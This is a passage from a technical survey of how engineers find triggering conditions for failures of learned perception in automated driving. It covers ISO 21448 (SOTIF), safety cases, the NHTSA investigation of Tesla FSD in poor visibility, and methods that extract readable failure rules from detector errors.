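# Automatically Discovered Decision Rules as Safety Evidence for Learned Perception in Automated Driving

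## Background: learned perception, SOTIF and safety cases

Automated vehicles and many cars with driver assistance use neural networks to detect people, objects and free space from sensor data. Engineers call this part of the system learned perception. The networks learn from training examples, whereas older software followed instructions written by programmers. Such a network can make a dangerous mistake even when every component works as designed. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) sets out how developers should look for the conditions that cause such mistakes. Some research groups now use software to find these conditions and write them as rules that people can read.

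Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is driving west on a country road shortly before sunset when a pedestrian steps out ahead. The camera delivers its image on time, the wiring is intact, and the software runs as designed, but the detector misses the pedestrian, so the car does not brake. Glare has lowered the contrast between the pedestrian and the background, and detectors depend on that contrast, as *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains.

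The example is invented, but regulators are investigating real ones. In March 2026 the US road-safety agency NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to perceive the road, to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine incidents, one of them fatal. The agency is concerned that the system fails to detect when glare or airborne matter degrades its cameras, or fails to warn the driver in time. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The agency had not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

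### Functional safety and SOTIF

ISO 26262 is the automotive standard for functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers faults such as a cracked solder joint or a programming error. The braking system in the low-sun example would meet the standard, because nothing in it malfunctioned.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from the limits of a system that works as built. The standard calls such a limit a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds. The specification may have a gap, for example because the developers never considered a sun ten degrees above the horizon. Or the system's performance may fall short, for example because the detector cannot pick out a person in that light even though the developers considered it. ISO acknowledges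 that either kind could be read as a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 already covers. It treats functional insufficiencies separately because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses only departures from it.

Functional-safety and SOTIF analyses can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Under ISO 26262, developers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it, and how well the people involved can control it. Hazards with low combined ratings are labelled QM (quality management) and need no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hands-off driving function that switches itself on where it should not because perception has misjudged the road. The functional-safety analysis rated this QM because the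 driver remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis of the same function found a hazard that could cause severe injuries, so the remaining risk had to be assessed. A team that used the QM label to decide which perception components to examine would have skipped the one that misjudged the road.

### What a learned detector does

SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator, is a convenient example because Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published nearly everything about it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network uses the camera image to classify whether the object is a pedestrian. The network divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, proposes boxes that might contain a person, each with a confidence score. It then discards boxes that largely duplicate one another. The car brakes if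 a remaining box has a high enough score and some further checks are passed.

A detector of this kind can miss a pedestrian, or it can report one who is not there and make the car brake unnecessarily, which is called ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but ghost braking as much harder for a driver to counteract. Lowering the score at which the car brakes generally reduces misses but increases ghost braking. Their requirements set numerical limits on both errors. For misses, the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of half-second sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. They added the second requirement because a single missed frame seldom matters, whereas several in a row can use up the braking distance.

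None of these requirements describes what a pedestrian looks like; the network learned that from its training images. The SMIRK team took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and simulated each in 616 scenarios with different walking speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. The team trained the detector on three of the figures and kept the other five for testing, so the detector was first tested on a child figure in the final verification. No document records which features of the three training figures the network relies on, whether the outline, the legs or the contrast with a green field.

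Developers cannot fully specify in advance what counts as a pedestrian. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that they can write a full specification for a component and then check the product against it. A training set cannot serve as that specification because it is always incomplete. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), building on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, think that more data would not solve the problem, because people understand a category like "pedestrian" partly through examples and no list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures it. Developers can still write partial specifications, such as a rule that a detector must reject any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall.

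The gap was still open in September 2026, when *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) attributed the difficulty of analysing the safety of learned modules to their lack of specifications. To address this, it builds on the "perception contract", a bound on what the module may output in some part of its environment. Engineers construct the bound from data and can then prove, say, that a car stays in its lane as long as the module keeps within the bound. They can only test whether the real module does so. The proof is rigorous but rests on an empirical premise, and something similar will be true of rules that software extracts from a network's behaviour.

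### Where the system should work, and what can happen there

Whether the low-sun miss counts against a system depends first on its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developers designed it. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow, covering only single-lane country roads with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. A pedestrian against low sun is therefore outside SMIRK's ODD, and its developers do not have to show that it would brake. If SMIRK were meant for use in a real car, which its developers expressly forbid, they would have to show that it notices when it has left its ODD. A commercial system for driving home from work could hardly exclude the evening sun without losing much of its usefulness.

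Within the ODD, ISO 21448 analyses safety in terms of scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the light and everyone present, while a scenario links several scenes over time and includes the participants' actions and goals. For example, a camera image of a man against the sun belongs to a scene, and the car's approach, the man's step off the verge and the next three seconds form a scenario. Whether anyone gets hurt can be assessed only at the scenario level.

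The standard sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the numbering:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

Before anyone has noticed the problem, the low-sun crossing is in area 3. A test drive or a crash report moves it to area 2, and a better camera may then move it to area 1. SOTIF work aims to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3 to an acceptable level. In their account of the standard in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out that developers can evaluate the known scenarios in area 2 explicitly but need statistics for the unknown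 ones in area 3. They also pass on a warning that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Moving fifty rare scenarios out of area 3 may therefore reduce risk less than moving one that occurs every sunny evening.

### The sequence of activities

ISO 21448 divides SOTIF work into numbered clauses. The table follows the account in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), with the low-sun case added as an illustration.

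| Clause | What developers do | In the low-sun case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify the function, its ODD and its design | State that the car brakes for pedestrians from sunrise to sunset |
| 6 | Identify hazards, rate them and set acceptance criteria | List "no braking for a person ahead" and decide how rare it must be |
| 7 | Identify insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge the system's response | Find out that the detector misses people who have the sun behind them |
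| 8 | Modify the system or restrict its use | Add a second sensor, or switch the function off in strong glare |
| 9 | Define the strategy for verification and validation | Decide which sun angles to test, and how often |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Repeat the crossing at those angles |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Search for trouble that nobody listed, such as sun on a wet road |
| 12 | Evaluate the remaining risk and recommend for or against release | Weigh what the tests left over |
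| 13 | Monitor the system in operation | Collect cases of late braking from cars on the road |

The process is more iterative than the table suggests. Whenever the risk fails the acceptance criteria, the work returns to clause 8 and the modified system is analysed again. Findings from the road under clause 13 also feed back into the process. The 2022 edition of the standard is still the published one, but a second edition entered the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

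Discovered rules would fit under clause 7, which requires developers to identify triggering conditions. A triggering condition is, roughly, a condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, and low sun is a candidate. Developers must also estimate how likely the resulting hazard is, so that they can compare the risk with the criteria from clause 6.

That estimate can be too low if it treats related conditions as independent. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the sun is low during 5% of driving time and that a pedestrian crosses ahead during 2% of it. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, of driving time. But people walk home around sunset. If pedestrians cross during 6% of the low-sun minutes, the two coincide in 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.3%, of driving time, three times as much. Reichenbächer and colleagues report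 that the standard obliges developers to account for this dependence when they use the rarity of a scenario to argue that the risk is low. A rule that names a condition without figures on how often it occurs, and with which other conditions, is not enough to complete that part of clause 7.

The standard leaves developers largely to decide how to find triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that it suggests analysing the system's architecture for possible insufficiencies but offers no concrete method for doing so. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects to the more basic presumption that developers can complete their specifications well enough before the cars go on the road. This objection has some force for learned perception, which lacks such a specification. Developers cannot get around this problem by testing everything, because sensor data vary in so many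 ways at once that validating the complete ODD is impossible, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024).

### Safety cases

All this work has to end in a form that an outsider can judge. The usual form is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, recommend drawing it as a diagram in which each claim rests on smaller claims, down to the evidence at the bottom. A miniature for the braking system might read:

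- **Claim:** Within its ODD, the system poses no unreasonable risk of hitting a pedestrian it failed to detect.
- **Argument:** The developers identified the scenarios in which it misses pedestrians, and reduced the risk from each to the acceptance criterion.
- **Evidence:** A list of those scenarios with the analysis behind it, and test results for each one from data that played no part in training.

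Real safety cases are far longer. The safety case for SMIRK's detector draws on 34 documents and other items, even though the detector is limited to scenes with one pedestrian and the sun overhead.

An assessor, the independent person or body that judges the case, will probably challenge the first half of the argument line. Test results can show that the system copes with every scenario on the list, but they don't cover scenarios that were left off it. In their diagrams, Hawkins and colleagues mark where a safety case relies on a set of identified hazardous scenarios, and they call for a further argument there, with its own evidence, that the set is complete and correct.

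Engineers have filled such lists mainly from experience, structured analysis and test driving, but software has begun to contribute. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns readable descriptions of the operating conditions under which perception becomes unreliable, for use in ODD specifications and safety cases. It cautions that a single description may represent the real conditions badly, and that much depends on how well people labelled the data. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates scene layouts, runs them in a simulator, and flags a layout as an area 3 scenario when the navigation software violates a safety boundary. It treats that layout as the triggering condition.

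That last step is hasty, because only some of the things in a layout need have contributed to the failure. The same problem affects a rule such as "the detector misses pedestrians when the sun is low". Images with low sun also tend to have long shadows and warm colours, and any of these could mislead the network. One way to find out is an intervention, in which engineers raise the sun in the simulator, leave everything else in place, and check whether the detector now finds the pedestrian. If it does, the rule has passed a test that a mere correlation might have failed. The following sections examine whether rules that software extracts and engineers check in this way can contribute to clause 7, and what they would then prove to an assessor.

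## What a triggering condition is and how engineers look for one

The ISO 21448 definition of a triggering condition covers system reactions that contribute to hazardous behaviour, as well as reactions that leave the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, some foreseeable kinds of misuse. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) word the definition slightly differently, saying that the reaction leads to the hazardous behaviour. "Contributing" is weaker but more useful, because it includes conditions that are dangerous only in combination with others.

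### From a condition to harm

In the low-sun example, the causal chain has five links:

1. A condition of the scenario: the sun stands low behind the pedestrian.
2. A functional insufficiency: the detector cannot pick out people at such low contrast.
3. A wrong output of a component: the detector reports no pedestrian.
4. Hazardous behaviour of the vehicle: the car does not brake.
5. Harm: the car hits the pedestrian.

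The insufficiency exists all day but has no effect until the sun is low. A car with a thermal camera might not have it, in which case low sun would not be a triggering condition for that car. A list of triggering conditions therefore applies to one system, and retraining the detector can make the list out of date.

The chain can also stop early, for example if radar picks up a pedestrian whom the camera missed. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) count an environmental factor as a triggering condition only if it leads to both a perception error and a hazard. Engineers who have shown only that low sun makes the detector miss people have reached the third link, so they have a candidate triggering condition. Any rule that software extracts from a detector's errors is also just a candidate.

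A triggering condition can interfere with any step of perception. In the account by Xing and colleagues, the sensor picks up a signal, its electronics turn the signal into an image or a cloud of points, and an algorithm extracts features and then identifies the object. Dense fog disturbs the light on its way to the camera, which degrades every later step. In other cases the sensor data are good, but the object's appearance makes it hard to identify. Their example is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla's camera system failed to recognise a white tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky. A different sensor may be the better remedy for fog, and more training images might have helped with the trailer.

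### Errors over time

A detector processes one image at a time, but a car's behaviour depends on many images in a row. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 km/h, its camera takes ten images a second, and a pedestrian is standing 50 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 27 metres to stop, so it has 23 metres to spare. It travels 1.9 metres between images. If the detector misses the pedestrian in twelve consecutive images, the car can no longer stop in time. If it misses the pedestrian in every second image, its error rate is 50%, but the car may start braking just one image late.

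Czarnecki and Kuwajima built their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) around this difference. STEAM replaces the single wrong output in the third link of the chain with a sequence of errors, and it classifies these sequences into patterns. In the accompanying method, engineers start from a hazardous behaviour of the vehicle and work backwards through the system's design to find which error patterns in each module could produce it. They therefore know which errors to look for before they ask what might cause them.

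The software behind the detector determines which patterns of missed detections are dangerous. Most systems have a tracker, which links detections from successive images and carries an object forward through short gaps. Once the tracker is following a pedestrian, missing that pedestrian in a single image does not change how the car drives, so the miss alone does not show that its cause is a triggering condition. But some trackers require, say, three detections in a row before they report a new object, so they would never report a pedestrian detected only in every second image. Low sun flickering through a row of roadside trees could conceivably produce that pattern.

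### Borderline cases

Engineers can confuse triggering conditions with hazards because both appear in the same analysis sheets. A hazard concerns what the vehicle does. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues identified two hazards for a small robot vehicle with emergency braking. It could fail to stop before hitting an obstacle, or it could brake for an object that is not there. Heavy snow is a triggering condition that can lead to either hazard, because it shortens the range of the robot's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and adds ghost points to the data.

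A triggering condition does not have to be rare. Low sun can be one, even though it occurs every clear evening. Rare objects often appear as examples, but an object that the detector recognises triggers nothing, however unusual it is. Rarity matters later, when developers estimate the risk.

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker calculates to fool a network, often one too small for a person to notice. ISO 21448 leaves attacks to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. A pattern of pixels that no light, weather or object could produce is also not a condition of a scenario. Stickers on a stop sign are harder to classify. They are a security matter if an attacker put them there, but a patch of mud with the same effect on the network would be a candidate triggering condition.

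Triggering conditions are harder to identify at the limits of the ODD. Developers choose those limits, but whether fog triggers a failure depends on the system. The robot vehicle's ODD specifies clear weather and dry asphalt, and the team then added snow, fog and rain to see what might go wrong. Strictly speaking, the robot should not drive in any of them. If it notices the fog and stops safely, there is no hazardous behaviour, so the fog is not a triggering condition. If it drives on, the fog has exposed an insufficiency in the function that should have recognised the edge of the ODD, and a missed obstacle would be a result of that insufficiency.

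Two conditions can also be dangerous only in combination. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in low sun on a dry road and 1% on a wet road at noon, but 40% when low sun reflects off a wet road. Both conditions contribute, and ISO 21448 allows several triggering conditions to activate one insufficiency, but recording the combination is safer because neither condition would attract attention alone. Engineers could check the combination by removing the sun or the water and seeing whether the misses stop. Removing the pedestrian would also stop the misses, but the pedestrian is not a triggering condition, because braking for pedestrians is the system's job and the analysis looks for what prevents it from doing that job.

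### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) involves several of these difficulties. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which cars using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. When NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026, the estimate had risen to 3.2 million, and the agency planned to analyse six recent incidents in addition to the nine it had already counted.

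Two functions may have failed in these crashes, the camera-based perception that should find the vehicle ahead and the degradation detection system that should detect when the cameras are impaired and alert the driver. Tesla introduced the detection system when it began to drop radar in 2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had already been installed, which suggests that it would have done little for the other six.

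NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, names glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common conditions. It defines "reduced visibility conditions" partly as those that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, since wipers and headlights can deal with them. Like the ISO concept, the definition depends on how a condition affects a particular system. NHTSA also uses the term "triggering conditions" in the letter, but for whatever sets off the degradation detector, which is nearly the opposite of the ISO meaning.

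Many of the questions are about how long the system takes to recognise the problem once an obscurity comes into view, to alert the driver, and to disengage after the alert. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how far it can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

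The crashes make glare, fog and dust strong candidates for triggering conditions, but they do not establish how much each contributed. Calculating a failure rate from the nine incidents would require figures on how often FSD cars pass through glare safely. The count may also be too low, because Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

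### Checklists, ontologies and STPA

Here the conditions were discovered through crashes. Engineers want to find them earlier, and they usually start with a checklist. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues built theirs from an annex of ISO 21448 and a British standard for describing ODDs. It branches from broad categories such as environmental conditions down to specific entries such as heavy snow. For each relevant entry, developers and other specialists discuss which part of the system it could affect, how severe the result would be and what might reduce the risk. They set numerical thresholds where they can, such as visibility below 200 metres for heavy fog.

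Such a discussion can uncover problems that have nothing to do with perception. The robot uses a published safe-distance formula to decide when to brake. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second and an assumed braking rate of 5 m/s², the formula gives 40 metres. If heavy rain reduced the braking rate to 3 m/s² (an invented figure), the robot would need about 46 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle even though its lidar had worked perfectly.

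A checklist requires a description of the system and people who understand it, and it is unlikely to reveal a condition that is neither on the list nor known to those people. In their first iteration, the robot's developers also added only one condition at a time, to make the cause of a hazard easier to identify. This is a sensible way to begin, but it cannot find a hazard that arises only when conditions combine, such as low sun and a wet road.

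An ontology, which is a structured vocabulary of kinds of things, their properties and the relations between them, makes the search more systematic. Xing and colleagues built one ontology for elements of the environment and another for the stages of perception, then connected the two to generate candidate conditions. For example, low reflectivity connects an object's surface with the stage at which a lidar's laser light bounces back. They assumed the worst case for every factor and left its plausibility for later assessment.

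The team applied the method to a self-driving road sweeper and obtained 87 triggering conditions. They tested 20 of these in the field, and eight caused risky behaviour. That is a good yield for a method that works from principles, and the work reaches the fourth link of the causal chain, which many studies do not. The field results are weak evidence about the other 67 conditions unless the team picked the 20 at random. The 87 conditions also form 3,741 pairs, far too many to test one by one in the field.

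The method is also weakest for learned perception. Engineers can reason about a sensor from physics, but Xing and colleagues considered a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical and instead used general features such as texture, colour and shape. With this ontology, engineers can infer that an unusual shape might confuse the network, but not that a particular network relies on, for example, visible legs.

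System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the control of the vehicle. Analysts model the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask what would happen if the controller omitted it, gave it when it should not, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon. They then look for possible causes. If the controller gives no brake command with a pedestrian ahead, the cause might be a detector blinded by the sun or a tracker that discards new objects too readily.

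STPA can thus find failures that arise from interactions between components, even when each component meets its own requirements. It needs a model of the control structure and analysts who know the system well. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) report in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that ISO 21448 advocates such analyses where engineers do not sufficiently understand how the system interacts with its surroundings. They object that STPA does not quantify those interactions. Analysts also cannot deduce from a control diagram which pedestrians a trained network will miss.

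### Hypothesis tests on lidar data

Adee and colleagues, most of them at Bosch, combined expert judgement with recorded data to supply the numbers. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. Two experts drew the first version. In it, the chance that the lidar's detector will miss an object depends on whether something hides the object (occlusion), whether part of it is cut off (truncation) and whether there are reflections. Weather, road condition and illumination affect this chance through the reflections.

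The team estimated the diagram's probabilities by counting. If the training data contain 1,000 fully visible objects without reflections and the detector missed 20 of them, the estimated probability of a miss under those conditions is 20/1,000, or 2%. A miss under the same conditions in the test data is therefore a surprise. To decide whether an outcome is surprising enough, the team calculated what share of outcomes in the training data had been at least as improbable, and set the limit at 5%. A scene with 40 objects should contain about two such surprises by chance. If it contains more, the experts examine the scene and try to work out what the diagram lacks.

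When the experts suggest a condition, the team adds it to the diagram, recalculates the probabilities and counts the flagged scenes again. If the condition explains some of those scenes, the count should fall. The experts still make the final decision, and can decline to accept the condition if the count falls only slightly or there is little data.

The recordings came from four lidars on the roof of a car, mostly on European motorways. In the test for missed objects, the experts could name a possible new condition in 33 flagged scenes and found none in another 29. Their suggestions included dense traffic, the dimensions of vehicles and cars loaded on a trailer. The team tested three suggestions for which it had labels, and also tried removing truncation:

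| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed objects | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban setting affects missed objects | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped, moving) affects missed objects | +29.02% | Rejected |
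| Truncation no longer affects missed objects | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The data could not show whether a motorway or urban setting mattered, because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from urban roads. The rejection of vehicle activity is encouraging, because the experts had suggested it in 11 scenes and a checklist would probably have kept it.

The method needs many labels, and cars on trailers remained untested because nobody had labelled them. In eight scenes, the experts attributed the surprise to errors in the ground-truth labels, the human annotations against which the team judged the detector. Such errors are not triggering conditions. Adee and colleagues split their data at random and acknowledge that training and test data are generally highly correlated, so a condition absent from the recordings will not appear in either part. They do not claim that the finished diagram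 is complete.

They also concede that a third, missing variable might explain the apparent effect of traffic density. Nobody varied the number of cars while keeping the rest of the scene fixed, so the arrow in the diagram still represents the experts' causal judgement, supported by a correlation. The study also measured missed objects, not vehicle behaviour. By the stricter criterion of Xing and colleagues, dense traffic is a well-supported candidate for a triggering condition, but a test of the whole vehicle would still have to show its effect on the vehicle's behaviour.

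### The present state

These studies date from 2022 and 2023, but the dependence on experts has continued since then. In their 2025 review, Patel and colleagues narrowed 1,014 search results to 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023. They also discuss a method that addresses the problem of pairs by systematically combining parameters to generate test scenarios, but they note that it still depends on expert knowledge.

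More recent work, such as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) and *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), automates more of the search. Software that extracts rules from a perception model's failures is meant to narrow the cause down to a few named features.

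## Extracting rules from a perception model's failures

To extract such a rule, engineers need the network's output, the correct answer and a description of the scene for each image. A simulator supplies the description automatically, because it builds the scene from exact values for the time of day, the weather and the position of every car. A recorded image has no such values, so people or another AI model must describe it. This difference determines what kinds of rules a method can find and how engineers can test them.

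### Precision and coverage

A behaviour rule is a readable statement of the features that make a model give a certain output, right or wrong. An example is "the detector reports a pedestrian when the image contains two legs under a torso". A failure rule is a readable statement of the features under which a model's output is likely to be wrong, such as "the detector misses pedestrians when the sun is below 15 degrees". An error slice is a group of inputs that share a feature and on which a model does much worse than average. The images that match a good failure rule form an error slice, but some methods output only the images, so people have to work out what they have in common.

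The precision of a rule is the share of cases matching the rule for which it holds. Its coverage is the share of all cases that it matches. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 500 of them:

| Failure rule | Matching pedestrians | Missed | Precision | Coverage | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Low sun, wet road | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1% | 12% |
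| Low sun, wet road, grey coat, umbrella | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.05% | 1% |

In this example, each added condition raises precision and lowers coverage. The last rule has perfect precision, but only five pedestrians match it. A detector that missed 55% of such pedestrians would still miss all five about 5% of the time. The detector found four in five of the pedestrians who match the first rule, yet that rule covers 40% of all misses. An engineer would probably choose the second rule to reproduce the failure in a simulator, but might start with the first to reduce the overall risk.

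Both numbers depend on the test data as well as the network. If the recordings came from a rainier region, more of the low-sun cases would have a wet road, and the precision of the first rule would rise even with the same detector.

The trade-off also appears in real data. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used detector on pedestrians in a large collection of driving images. The detector's average error rate was about 5.7%. Among the five worst slices they found, the largest contained 34.4% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 12.6%. The slice with the highest error rate, 22.1%, contained 14.2% of the pedestrians.

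### Rules from simulated scenes

*A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) presents an early method for deriving rules from scene descriptions and turning those rules back into scene descriptions. The scenes are written in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a family of scenes. In Scenario 1, a car is standing illegally on a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated road. The program fixes the position and direction of the camera car. It draws a time between 6:00 and 18:00, a spot on the island and an angle for the other car, which must be 5 to 20 metres away. The program does not specify the weather, car model or colour, so the software draws them at random from 14 weather types, 14 models and the full range of colours.

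The team rendered each scene with the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave the image to SqueezeDet, a compact neural network that detects objects. They had trained it on 10,000 other images from the same game. Next they had to label each image as correct or incorrect, which is less simple than it sounds because an image may contain several cars. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the detector's boxes that are right (P) with the share of real cars that it finds (R):

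F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An image counted as correct if its score exceeded 0.8. If the scene contains one car and the detector finds it but also reports a second car that is not there, P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67, so the image is incorrect although the detector missed nothing. If the scene contains four cars and the detector finds three, P is 1, R is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86, so the image is correct even if the missed car is the one cutting into the lane. A rule learned from these labels therefore predicts low scores, which do not always coincide with the errors that matter for safety.

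For each of four scenarios, the team generated 950 images for learning rules and another 950 for testing them. They used two standard techniques:

- **Decision trees** split the images repeatedly by a threshold on one feature, such as "distance below 9 metres", so that correct and incorrect images end up in different branches. Each path through the tree is a rule.
- **Anchors** start from a single image and look for a few conditions that are enough to keep the output nearly always the same while the other features vary.

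The anchor technique needs thousands of trial scenes, and rendering them all in the game would have been too slow. The team therefore trained a simpler model to predict from a scene's features whether SqueezeDet would succeed, and extracted the anchors from that model. These anchors describe the simpler model, so they need to be checked against SqueezeDet itself.

In the last step of the method, the team checked each failure rule by adding its conditions to the Scenic program, generating 500 new images from the refined program and counting how many SqueezeDet got wrong. The table gives the best result for each scenario.

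| Scenario | Correct images: all → matching the success rule | Incorrect images: all → from the refined program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Car on a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| 2. One car partly hiding another | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
| 3. Three cars merging, sun ahead | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| 4. One car cutting in, another over the centre line | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

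The figures for incorrect images are the stronger evidence, because the team generated those images after finalizing the rules. For the success rules, it used the same test images to choose the most precise rule and to report its precision, which tends to overstate that precision.

The team also tried to improve the rules by recording which neurons were active for correct and incorrect images, then using these patterns to sort the images into finer classes before learning the rules. For Scenario 1, this raised the precision of the anchor rule for correct detections from 72.7% to 89.4%. However, the method usually made failure rules worse, which the team attributes to the lack of any activity pattern that most failures shared.

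Precision was high, but coverage was probably low. The failure rule for Scenario 1 applies only when the other car is within 8.84 metres, in a certain place, and one particular car model out of 14. If the software picks each car model equally often, the rule can match at most one scene in 14, or 7%. Kim and colleagues report that it covers 69.2% of the feature space, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. They also report that their failure rules matched very few of the failures in the test set, and sometimes none. At 7% coverage, the Scenario 1 rule could match at most 18% of that scenario's failures.

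The rule for Scenario 4 is more extreme, specifying the models of three cars and narrow ranges for two of their colours. About one in 180,000 uniformly random scenes would match it, yet the perception model failed on 57.3% of the scenes built to match it. Some of the rule's conditions may well be unnecessary, but the team did not report testing this by removing them one at a time.

### A place instead of a cause

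The only condition in the success rule for Scenario 1 is that the other car's x-coordinate on the game's map is at least −198.1. The camera car is at −209.1, so Kim and colleagues interpret the rule as a distance and conclude that the detector does well when the other car is more than 11 metres away. They call this counter-intuitive, since a nearer car looks larger.

The interpretation works only because the camera never moved. If the camera car stood 30 metres further along the road, the same coordinate would correspond to a different distance, and on any other road it would mean nothing. An engineer could not put the coordinate into a list of triggering conditions, because the list has to apply wherever the vehicle drives.

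It is also uncertain whether distance is the cause. The team had added the distance between the two cars to the list of features, but the most precise rule used the coordinate. This may be chance, or the coordinate may carry further information, such as where the car appears in the image or what stands behind it. More images from the same program cannot settle the question because they all share the same camera position, so a rule that only identifies a location could still predict well on them. Engineers would have to place the car at the same distance in front of a different background.

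Scenario 3 resembles the low-sun example, because the team chose a location where the sun rises in front of the camera car and causes glare. The resulting failure rule requires a time no later than 8:00, the game's "neutral" weather, a certain heading for the nearest car and little red in the colour of the third car. The program had no feature for the sun's height, so the hour probably stands in for it. On a real road, the sun at 8:00 may be high in June and still below the horizon in December. "Sun below 15 degrees" would be a better condition, but no algorithm can find it unless the data include the sun's height.

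Scenario 2 had a similar problem. The game sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera although the program contained none, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues suspect that these pedestrians spoiled the rules for this scenario. The game did not record them, so no rule could include them. The best failure rule combines a time after 7:30, any weather but neutral and a distance below 11.3 metres. The success rule has the same conditions on time and weather, so those conditions cannot explain why SqueezeDet fails on only some images.

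### From real failures to simulator parameters

Kim and colleagues' rules refer to a simulator's parameters, so their method cannot explain an error on a photograph. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) addressed this gap with SEDE, presented in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*. SEDE starts from real images on which a network has failed and searches a simulator for scenes on which the network seems to fail for the same reason.

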